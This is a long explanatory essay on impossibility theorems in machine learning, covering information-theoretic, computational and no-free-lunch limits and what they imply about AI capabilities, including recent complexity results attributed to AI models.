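# Proofs of impossibility in machine learning and what they say about AI capabilities

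## What a proof of impossibility has to state

Machine learning is the study of learners, which are procedures that take data and return a rule for predicting or acting. A method that draws a line through ten points is a learner, and so is the training of a large language model. Most work in the field tries to make learners better. A smaller body of work in information theory (the mathematics of data and communication), learning theory and complexity theory (the study of how many steps a computation takes) proves that some learning goals cannot be achieved. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an impossibility theorem as showing that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". Most mistakes about such theorems come from neglecting the words "as described in the claim".

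A fair coin is the simplest case. Nobody can predict its flips correctly more than half the time on average. Suppose a predictor calls heads with probability $p$. The coin lands heads with probability ½, independently of everything the predictor has seen, so the chance of a correct call is $p \cdot ½ + (1-p) \cdot ½ = ½$ for any value of $p$. The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor arrives at $p$, so it applies equally to a gambler, a neural network or a computer of any size with a record of every earlier flip.

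The statement is about accuracy "on average", so individual predictors can do better by luck. A person who calls ten flips gets all ten right with probability 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand callers will usually include a few with perfect records. The statement also assumes that the coin lands "independently of everything the predictor has seen". A computer that works out the landing from film of the coin leaving the thumb could do much better than half without contradicting the theorem, because that assumption would not hold.

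### The six items

A proof of impossibility has to specify the task, the distribution, the class of machines, the resources, the standard of success and the assumptions. The distribution is the probability of each case of the task. Resources include data, time and memory. Some theorems concern a single distribution, while others concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instance or distribution in a class. Finding a name in an unsorted list of 1,000 takes about 500 looks on average and 1,000 in the worst case, which may never come up.

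A much harder theorem, from November 2026, has the same six parts. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers (a matrix). For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$, while the better-known determinant is $ad - bc$. For larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in their minus signs. Fast methods for computing the determinant have long existed, but models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no small algebraic circuit can compute the permanent. An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, uses only addition and multiplication, and can freely reuse intermediate results (*VP ≠ VNP*, 2026, on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch). Anthropic's version is a lower bound, a proof that a task needs at least a stated amount of some resource. For an $n \times n$ table, the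 circuit needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant $c > 0$. As $n$ grows, this eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{10}$.

| Item | Predicting a fair coin | Computing the permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Call the next flip | Compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ table |
| Distribution | Heads and tails at ½ each, flips independent | None: the circuit must be right on every table |
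| Class of machines | Anything at all | Algebraic circuits |
| Resources | Every earlier flip, unlimited computing | A number of operations bounded by a fixed power of $n$ |
| Standard of success | Right more than half the time on average | Exactly right |
| Assumptions | The flip is independent of what the predictor sees | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 is not 0 |

The entry at the bottom right matters because the lower bounds hold in every number system except those "of characteristic 2", where 1 + 1 = 0, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In those systems −1 equals 1, so the minus signs make no difference and the permanent is the determinant. The row for machines matters just as much, because an algebraic circuit cannot look at the individual digits of an entry, compare two entries or branch on the result. An ordinary program can do all of this, so the theorem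 does not settle what ordinary programs can do.

Summaries of impossibility results often leave out the conditions under which the results hold. Brcic and Yampolskiy compiled a long table of theorems that bear on AI, with a column for whether anyone has proved them. In that column, a classical law about regulators is qualified as holding "under perfect information and infinite speed". Yampolskiy's own result on the uncontrollability of AI is listed as not fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions", so it is much weaker than its name suggests.

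### Changing one item

The one-time pad, a method of encryption, shows how much can depend on a single entry. Two people share a secret string of random bits, called the pad, that is as long as the message and that they use only once. The sender compares the message and the pad bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the sender transmits 1101.

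An eavesdropper who sees only the ciphertext 1101 learns nothing about which four-bit message was sent, because each of the sixteen possible messages produces 1101 with exactly one pad, and all sixteen pads were equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help her, because trying every pad only produces the list of all sixteen messages, which she could have written down before the transmission.

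If the eavesdropper also has the pad, she can compare 1101 with 0110 by the same rule and recover the message, 1011. The task is no longer impossible, even though the task itself, the distribution of messages, the machine and the standard of success are the same and only her data have changed. Breaking an assumption can also weaken the result. If the sender uses one pad for two messages, the eavesdropper can combine the two transmissions to cancel the pad and learn every position at which the messages differ.

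Scholars in other fields have drawn the same lesson from their own impossibility theorems. Arrow's theorem, in voting theory, shows that no rule for merging individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a certain set of fairness conditions. Most theorists did not give up on fair procedures in response. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) describes how they altered the conditions, modified the goal or questioned the framework, and argues that a clear list of assumptions already points to the possible ways out. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) uses the example of Bell's inequalities, which limit the statistics that a certain class of physical models can produce. It argues that such a result rules something out only relative to a question, and that some results of this type rule out nothing when the question changes from how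 nature works to what engineers can build. The coin theorem is still proven, and anyone who wants to escape its conclusion has to name the item that fails.

### Measuring information

Three quantities make the talk of what data "contain" exact.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a source, in bits. If the outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its flips are easier to predict.

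Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It equals the entropy of one minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. A roll of a fair die has 2.58 bits of entropy, and learning whether the result is odd or even reveals 1 of them. If a one-time pad encrypts one of sixteen equally likely messages, the transmission alone reveals 0 bits about the message, while the transmission and the pad together reveal all 4.

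Entropy measures a source, not the individual strings it produces. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, or any other object, is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. A million zeros have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. So do the first million digits of π, although they look patternless, because a short program can print them. A million fair coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

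### The order of the quantifiers

"Every learner fails on some task" is worded much like "some task defeats every learner", but it is a weaker claim, because different learners may fail on different tasks.

For any program that guesses the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, without using chance, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of the program's guess. So every such learner fails on some task, but no sequence built this way defeats all of them, because a second program can run the first, reverse each guess and be right every time. The no free lunch theorems likewise show that each learner's success on some tasks comes with failure on others, but they do not show that there is a task no learner can learn.

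Proving that some task defeats every learner is still weaker than identifying the task. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits and only $2^{1000} - 1$ shorter programs, so at least one of the strings has no shorter program, but this counting argument doesn't identify which one. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, shows that any given formal system of mathematics can prove high Kolmogorov complexity for specific strings only up to some limit, though nearly all long strings lie above it. The results on coin flips and on the permanent are of the strongest type, "this task defeats every learner" (or every machine in the stated class), and an argument about a particular AI capability needs a result of this type.

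The order also matters in more technical statements. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form, with $n$ true-or-false variables, has an assignment that makes it true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the claim that there is a $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time $2^{cn}$. The same $c$ must work for every algorithm. If the order were reversed, so that each algorithm could have its own $c$, the statement would allow an endless series of better algorithms, taking $2^{n/2}$ steps, $2^{n/3}$, $2^{n/4}$, and so on.

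### When the answer is there but takes too long to find

Random pads as long as the message are inconvenient to carry, so practical systems stretch a short secret key, of perhaps 128 bits, into a long string that looks random. This introduces a different kind of limit. Suppose the message is a million bits of English text. There are only $2^{128}$ keys, and almost certainly only one of them turns the transmission into readable English. The transmission therefore determines the message, but an eavesdropper who tries a trillion keys a second needs about $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

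The true one-time pad imposes an information-theoretic limit, which holds however much computing the learner has, because the data do not contain the answer. The stretched key imposes at most a computational limit, which means that the data determine the answer but finding it takes too many steps. It may not impose even that, because nobody has proved that there is no shortcut through the keys. A theorem that such a message is safe has to assume there is no shortcut, which makes it a conditional result, one that holds only if some unproved assumption is true.

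The main distinction in complexity theory is between problems that can be solved in polynomial time and problems that can't. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps, on inputs of size $n$, stays below some fixed power of $n$, up to a constant factor. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ has 31 digits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle can be slow but checking a completed grid takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group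 is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems include 3-SAT, finding large groups of mutual friends, and planning the shortest tour through a list of cities. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, though most computer scientists believe that the two differ. A proof that a learning problem is NP-hard therefore shows that it is intractable only if P ≠ NP, and even then only in the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

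Hardness assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis; Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that even counts the satisfying assignments. Two other widely believed hardness assumptions were refuted at about the same time, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that no algorithm can decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero substantially faster than the standard method, which takes about $n^2$ steps. Many people had failed to find such an algorithm, but Anthropic's model reduced the exponent to 1.9992. Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard" remain valid when the hypothesis is refuted, but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. Fortnow stresses that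 the failure of the hypothesis doesn't show that the problem is easy either.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

Some tasks are impossible in principle, such as predicting a fair coin toss better than chance or decrypting a message encrypted with a one-time pad without having the pad. No future machine will be able to do them as long as the assumptions hold.

Other things are impossible by a particular method. In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that past a certain depth of reasoning, a language model's accuracy hits a ceiling that "no amount of training moves". According to the first chapter, the theorem covers further training that keeps the same network design (the decoder-only transformer), and it assumes a hypothesis about the distribution of reasoning steps. Guo's own remedy is to hand long computations to an external tool. Even if the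 proof is right, it applies to one design working unaided and does not show that the tasks are impossible for an AI system that can run a program.

A proof can also show that a task is impossible within given resources. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best achievable exponent is exactly 9/4. For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion steps instead of a trillion. Matrix multiplication is possible, but no method can do it with an exponent of 2.2.

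Resource limits can also make something that is possible on paper impossible on a machine. The algorithm OpenAI used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis beats exhaustive search once $n$ is large enough. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version attaining the main theorem's bound tries every possibility whenever the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer has enough memory to hold a formula of that size.

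## Limits set by the information in the data

The kind of limit that protects a one-time pad also applies to learning. A learner needs a certain number of bits of information to settle a question. If the data contain fewer, no learner can avoid some error, whatever machine it runs on.

### Counting hypotheses

If exactly one of $N$ hypotheses is true, a learner needs $\log_2 N$ bits of information to identify it every time, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. In the game of twenty questions, there are only $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences of answers. A player who must always name the right object can therefore distinguish at most that many objects, however well she chooses the questions. If some hypotheses are initially more likely than others, the entropy of their probability distribution replaces $\log_2 N$.

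The answer to a yes-or-no question carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If one of 1,024 programs is correct, ten questions that each rule out half of the remaining programs would identify it. But suppose the learner can only run the programs one at a time and find out whether each one passes. The first test will almost certainly fail, so its result carries only about 0.01 bits, and the search may take 1,023 tests. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, uses a similar comparison to explain why machine learning has progressed so steadily on code. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for a whole program, while training on existing code gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. The lowest tasks in Zhao's ranking are those in which different hypotheses produce identical observations, so no number of observations gives any information about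 which hypothesis is correct.

The count covers only hypotheses that the learner has to tell apart. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters (adjustable numbers) has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. But training doesn't have to supply 16 billion bits, because a great many settings give practically the same answers and any of them will do.

### Noise in the task

Even a learner that knows the distribution perfectly makes mistakes if the same input sometimes goes with different answers. Take a gardener who predicts from a seed's weight whether it will sprout. Half of the seeds are heavy, and 90% of those sprout. The other half are light, and 30% of those sprout. The best possible rule is to predict that heavy seeds sprout and light ones don't. It is wrong on 10% of the heavy seeds and 30% of the light ones, or 20% overall. This minimum is the Bayes error. In general the best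 rule picks the likeliest answer $y$ for each input $x$, so the Bayes error is the average over $x$ of

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

Testing a million more seeds would only confirm the percentages, but measuring a second property of each seed could lower the minimum error. If half of the light seeds are old and never sprout, while 60% of the fresh light ones do, a gardener who also knows the age gets only 20% of the light seeds wrong, and the overall minimum falls to 15%. The Bayes error of a task therefore depends on which inputs are available.

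Language models have the same kind of floor. In training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave the actual one. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the average loss as $H(Y \mid X)$, the entropy of the output once the input is known, plus a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. More data and larger models can shrink the penalty but not the entropy. A model can still give excellent answers when this floor is high, since it can solve an equation correctly without being able to guess whether the textbook's next word was "so" or "hence".

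### Fano's inequality

Between data that settle the question and data that reveal nothing, Fano's inequality gives the minimum error. If $N$ hypotheses are equally likely and the data carry $I$ bits of mutual information about which is true, then any learner names the wrong one with probability

$$e \geq 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

With 1,024 hypotheses, a learner needs 10 bits. If the data carry 4, the error is at least $1 - (4+1)/10$, or 50%.

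The proof starts from the 6 of 10 bits that the learner still lacks after seeing the data. Suppose the learner guesses, and an oracle then reveals the truth in two steps. The oracle first says whether the guess was right, which provides at most 1 bit. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability $e$, the oracle then names the true hypothesis, which provides at most 10 bits. Together the two steps must provide the missing 6 bits, so $1 + 10e \geq 6$, and $e$ is at least one half.

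How close a learner can come to that floor depends on the form of the information. Each row here describes data that carry 4 bits about the 1,024 hypotheses, except the last, which exceeds 4 by less than a thousandth of a bit.

| What the data consist of | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| Four reliable yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the list | 98.4% |
| The full answer with probability 40%, otherwise a blank | 59.9% |
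| The name of one hypothesis, right half the time and otherwise a random wrong one | 50% |

The last row shows that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions about the data. The first row shows how optimistic the bound can be. Four halvings leave 64 candidates, and the learner can pick only one of them. Under Fano's inequality, a near miss also counts the same as any other error. If the hypotheses are 1,024 temperatures a hundredth of a degree apart, a learner could be wrong nearly every time and still be useful.

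### How many examples a class of rules requires

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the variety of the rules a learner can choose from. Counting the rules doesn't help because most learners have infinitely many. A class of yes-or-no rules *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

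Rules of the form "yes above this threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single point either way, but with two points no threshold gives yes to the lower and no to the higher. Straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side have a VC dimension of 3. Lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, and every other arrangement of four points also has a labelling that no line can produce. With $n$ measurements per case instead of two, such linear rules have a VC dimension of $n + 1$.

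In 1989 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved a lower bound on sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Let the class have VC dimension $d$ of at least 2, and let the true rule be any member of it. A learner that achieves an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with 99% probability, for every such rule and every distribution, needs at least

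$$m \geq \frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

examples, for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/8. For linear rules on 1,000 measurements, $d$ is 1,001, so an error of 1% takes at least 3,125 examples and an error of 0.1% takes at least 31,250.

The proof constructs a distribution on which learning is slow. It takes 1,001 points that the class shatters, puts 92% of the probability on one of them, and spreads the other 8% evenly over the remaining 1,000. It labels those 1,000 points by coin flips, which the class allows because it shatters them. Out of 3,125 examples, about 250 fall on the rare points, so typically at least 750 of those points remain unseen. The learner has no information about their labels and gets about half of them wrong, for an error of about 3%.

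A number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, plus some to secure the stated probability, is also enough for the best learners. A finite VC dimension is therefore necessary and sufficient for learning under every distribution, as Zhao notes. The class of all rules on an infinite set of inputs has infinite VC dimension, which leads to the no free lunch theorems of the next section. A learner may need far fewer examples on an easier distribution. If the yes cases and no cases form two tight, distant clusters, a handful of examples is enough, even with 1,000 measurements per case. So the theorem doesn't prove that a particular real dataset is too small unless someone also shows that the data resemble the hard distribution.

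### Processing cannot add information

People often argue that an AI system cannot get out more than its makers put in. The nearest true statement is the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be something unknown, $X$ some data that depend on it, and $Y$ anything that a procedure computes from $X$ alone, possibly with the help of random choices. Then

$$I(M;Y) \leq I(M;X).$$

To see why, suppose someone has $X$. She can run the procedure herself, including its coin flips, to produce $Y$, so adding $Y$ to $X$ tells her nothing more about $M$. If she then keeps only $Y$, she may lose information about $M$ but cannot gain any. In symbols, $I(M;Y) \leq I(M;X,Y) = I(M;X) + I(M;Y \mid X)$, and the last term is zero because, once $X$ is fixed, $Y$ depends only on random choices unrelated to $M$.

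A blurred photograph of a number plate might leave eight plates equally likely. Software can turn it into a sharp picture of one plate, but the picture will show the right plate only one time in eight. The software adds the sharp detail using general information about what plates look like, which does not help to choose among the eight.

The inequality limits the information a machine can have about the world, but it doesn't limit what the machine can work out from that information, because mutual information takes no account of the work of computing. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Anyone who has the number has, in this sense, all the information about them, so finding that they are 89 and 97 adds zero bits. By the same measure, the proof about the permanent added zero bits to the axioms of mathematics.

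Combining sources is also allowed, and two sources together can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. For example, an encrypted message and its one-time pad together reveal the original message, though neither does alone. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can likewise connect facts even if no single writer knew all of them.

The inequality also does not apply once new data come in. It assumes that $Y$ depends on $M$ only through $X$, but a laboratory measurement, a web search or a question to the user gives $Y$ another connection to $M$.

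Checking answers can also raise performance greatly. A model that solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a checker that recognizes a correct solution can pick it out. If the checker is a program that verifies proofs, its result follows from axioms the system already had, whereas the result of an experiment is new data. Both cases are consistent with the inequality, as are the systems that surpass their human training data, which a later section describes.

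### Models trained on their own output

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality to a series of models, each trained on a mix of outside data and the previous model's output. The share of outside data in round $t$ is $\alpha_t$. If $\alpha_t$ is zero, each new model gets information about the truth only through its predecessor, so that information cannot increase from one round to the next.

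Zenil adds two ways that models get worse when they are trained on earlier models' outputs. The first is the loss of rare material. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs misses it 37% of the time, and a successor that copies the sample exactly will then never produce it. The second is drift. Each round of training adds a small random error, and without outside data to correct them, the errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk.

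The theorem establishes only that some diversity disappears in each round, not how quickly. For successors that exactly copy a sample of $n$ outputs, a standard calculation shows that the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/n$ each round. Halving that chance takes about 700 rounds with samples of 1,000, and about 700 million rounds with samples of a billion.

The result depends on the outside share falling to zero. Zenil proves that a constant share, however small, brings an idealized model back to the true distribution. Even a share that falls to zero can be enough in that setting, where each round multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha_t$, with $\alpha_t$ the outside share in round $t$. The error tends to zero if the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they do, and the fraction of the original error that remains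 is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots$, which tends to zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they don't, and the error never falls below about 29% of its original size. If each round also introduces random error, the samples must also grow fast enough.

Zenil concludes that the singularity, a runaway process of AI improving itself, is not near without a different kind of method. This conclusion also requires the premise that a self-improving system would receive less and less signal from outside. Zenil defends the premise by pointing out that the strong versions of the idea describe systems that need progressively less human or environmental input. But Zenil's definition of outside signal includes feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and answers validated by an external checker. The theorem concerns systems isolated from all such signal, and an AI system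 that ran its own experiments could do without people altogether and still have a large $\alpha_t$.

Zenil accepts that games with fixed rules fall outside the theorem, but replies that language and physical reality offer no perfect checker. A checker doesn't have to be perfect, however, to provide information. A verdict that is right 60% of the time on an evenly balanced question provides about 0.03 bits, and many such verdicts can settle the question if their errors are independent. Zenil also argues that a checker that is itself a trained model can degrade along with the rest of the system, which is a real concern when the checker is trained on the outputs of the model it checks.

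### Ceilings on reliability

The theorem in Majumdar's paper concerns a single answer. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the target output. The reliability ceiling is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

the fraction of the uncertainty about the target that the prompt removes. Since the model computes its answer from the prompt, the data-processing inequality implies that the answer cannot carry more information about the target than the prompt does. No increase in size or training changes that.

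The result depends on the assumption that the model sees only the prompt. Majumdar divides the shortfall $1 - R^*$ into a part that more context, such as a missing file of code, could remove, and a subjective part, where there is no fixed answer. Retrieval, tools and better prompts raise $R^*$ by removing some of the first part.

Majumdar also counts missing world knowledge as hidden context in factual questions, which is misleading. The capital of Australia is the same every time someone asks, so the question alone determines it and the ceiling is 1, even if a model doesn't know the answer. The ceiling falls below 1 only when the same prompt has different right answers on different occasions, as when someone asks for today's share price without giving the date.

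The theorem limits how reliably a model can reproduce one particular target, which is rarely what a user wants from creative work. Suppose users ask for limericks on 1,024 topics, each topic has 1,024 good limericks, and the target is one of these at random. The target has 20 bits of entropy and the prompt reveals 10 of them, so the ceiling $R^*$ is 0.5. Yet a model that always writes one of the good limericks on the right topic would please every user. For code, Majumdar counts any program that passes the tests as correct. If any good limerick on the right topic also counted as correct, $R^*$ in this example would be 1.

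As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The leading models have similar scores, well below full marks, on most of the writing benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks where their scores are similar, those scores are nearly perfect. This pattern fits the theory, but noisy grading or similar training would also produce similar scores, and comparing scores does not measure $R^*$.

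A second result in the paper is about how errors build up as a model writes token by token. With a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. The proposition as printed assumes that the error rate per step is *at most* some $\varepsilon$, which is also true of a model that never errs. The conclusion follows only if the rate is *at least* $\varepsilon$ and the model cannot go back and repair its errors. Majumdar notes that checks made while the model writes slow the build-up, especially for code.

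### Meaning, intent and the prompt

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and reads two people's messages without ever seeing the world they live in. They argued that it could not learn what the messages mean. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn a version of this question into a bound. Let $M$ be what a speaker means, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, which the speaker and listener share. The uncertainty that remains for a reader who has only the utterance splits into two parts:

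$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The total ambiguity combines what remains even in context with what the context would have cleared up. Fano's inequality converts this total into an upper limit on how often an interpretation can be correct.

Their main test on natural language uses Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out pronouns. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" if the situation makes that clear. The researchers took 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, 20.3% of which lacked the pronoun, and trained a decoder to recover it from the internal activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The theoretical ceiling was about 94% accuracy. A simple rule that uses the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, and the models did not do considerably better. If both figures assume perfect accuracy on the pronouns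 that are present, the rule gets about a quarter of the missing ones right and the ceiling corresponds to about 70%. The models' small gain over the rule is the informative result, because the theorem is already proved and models staying below the ceiling adds no support for it.

The result assumes that the reader never sees the context, which Cheng and Cotterell define to include the earlier conversation. The bound therefore applies to interpreting one line in isolation, and a person who saw only that subtitle would face the same bound. A language model that reads the preceding lines of dialogue already has part of $C$. The paper's title refers to learning from textual corpora, but most utterances in a corpus have other text around them. Pictures, sound and knowledge of who is speaking would raise the bound further.

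Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, use Fano's inequality on the user's side of the exchange. A user has one of $K$ equally likely tasks in mind, and at most $B$ bits about which one it is survive the writing of the prompt and the system's processing of it. If no single response serves two of the tasks, the average loss is at least a positive constant times

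$$1 - \frac{B + 1}{\log_2 K},$$

with $B$ in bits. One of their examples is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. All severities within a tenth of the range produce the same report, so the system cannot tell them apart, and a small error remains however good the model is. A hundred-point scale would reduce that error, which depends on the square of the interval, by a factor of 100.

The theorem sets a significant limit only when $B$ is small compared with $\log_2 K$. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-word prompt could in principle distinguish among more than $2^{400}$ tasks. Mguni and colleagues are right that a prompt may convey less in practice, because users leave things out and systems may discard part of what users write. They also conclude that every system with a finite channel fails on some family of tasks, but this follows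 from choosing a family too large for the channel. The result doesn't identify a family that people need, and it applies equally to a human expert who works from written instructions. Follow-up questions, images and memory of earlier sessions all increase $B$.

The same paper proves a separate lower bound on loss for systems whose safety rules forbid certain outputs. If the rules forbid the response the user wants, some loss is inevitable even when the system understands the request perfectly. Only a change to the rules can lower this bound, because more information about the task doesn't change which outputs are permitted.

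### How much a model can store

The storage capacity of a model's parameters also limits what it can learn. A 16-bit parameter has only 2^16 possible values, so it cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, and trained models store far less. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They found that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes of random data.

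Other measurements vary with the material and the training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after they cut the precision to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter from random-label tests on a family of small models. The latest figure, from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (July 2026), is 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model. The paper presents this figure as a lower bound, partly because the training was short.

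Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier work had underestimated capacity because it trained and tuned models too little. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize $N$ random facts perfectly, for eleven values of $N$ from 45 to 49,920, and showed it each fact up to 40,000 times. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of $N$. This is consistent with the counting limit because their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every entity and relation and grows with the number of facts. Random facts cannot be compressed, so as $N$ increases, most of the information has to be in that table. The experiment gives no new figure for bits per parameter.

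All these figures are for material that a model can only memorize. When Basareh and colleagues used facts with a regular structure, such as relations that hold in both directions, the models used the regularity to store more of them. A model that can search a database doesn't need to store its contents.

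## Why no learner succeeds on every possible task

Examples help a learner with unseen cases only if something connects those cases to the ones it has seen. In the 1990s, David Wolpert worked out what happens when there is no such connection. His results became known as the no free lunch theorems, and an example with three inputs is enough to show how they work.

### Three inputs, two of them seen

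Suppose a task has three possible inputs, A, B and C, and the right label for each is yes or no. There are eight ways to label the inputs, all equally likely. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner, the copier, predicts that C has the same label as B, and another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite label.

| Labels of A and B | Copier's prediction for C | Contrarian's prediction for C | Right if C is yes | Right if C is no |
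|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | no | Copier | Contrarian |
| yes, no | no | yes | Contrarian | Copier |
| no, yes | yes | no | Copier | Contrarian |
| no, no | no | yes | Contrarian | Copier |

Every learner is right in four of the eight equally likely cases. For each pair of labels for A and B, the label for C is yes in one case and no in the other, so any prediction is right in exactly one of the two. The same argument works for any number of inputs. If every labelling is equally likely, each label is an independent fair coin flip, so the labels a learner has seen give no information about the rest.

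Wolpert counts only errors on unseen inputs. A learner that memorizes the labels of two inputs and guesses the label of a third, C, gets 83% of the three labels right on average, but it has learned nothing about C.

The theorem also covers methods for choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several candidate learners on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one with the most errors. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the two methods do equally well when averaged over all labellings. He treats the uniform distribution over labellings as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world, and holds that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the tasks it meets. But he argues that cross-validation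 can't be defended just by saying that the real distribution isn't uniform. Someone would have to specify the real distribution and show that it suits the method, because wins and losses also balance across all possible distributions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert. To treat all labellings as equally likely is to assume that past cases never tell us anything about future ones, and Wolpert gives no reason to assume this about labellings or, one level up, about distributions. They also set out what cross-validation does guarantee, whatever the true labelling, if the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose half of $n$ examples are for training $m$ candidates and the other half for comparing them. The expected error of the winner is then at most

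$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

above that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points.

This guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If labels are assigned by coin flips, every candidate is wrong half the time, so picking the best one achieves nothing. If there are far more possible inputs than examples, anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation by only a few percentage points on any task, but it can lose by nearly 100. The two methods perform equally well on average only because patternless labellings, where the margins are tiny, far outnumber the others.

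### A failing task for every learner

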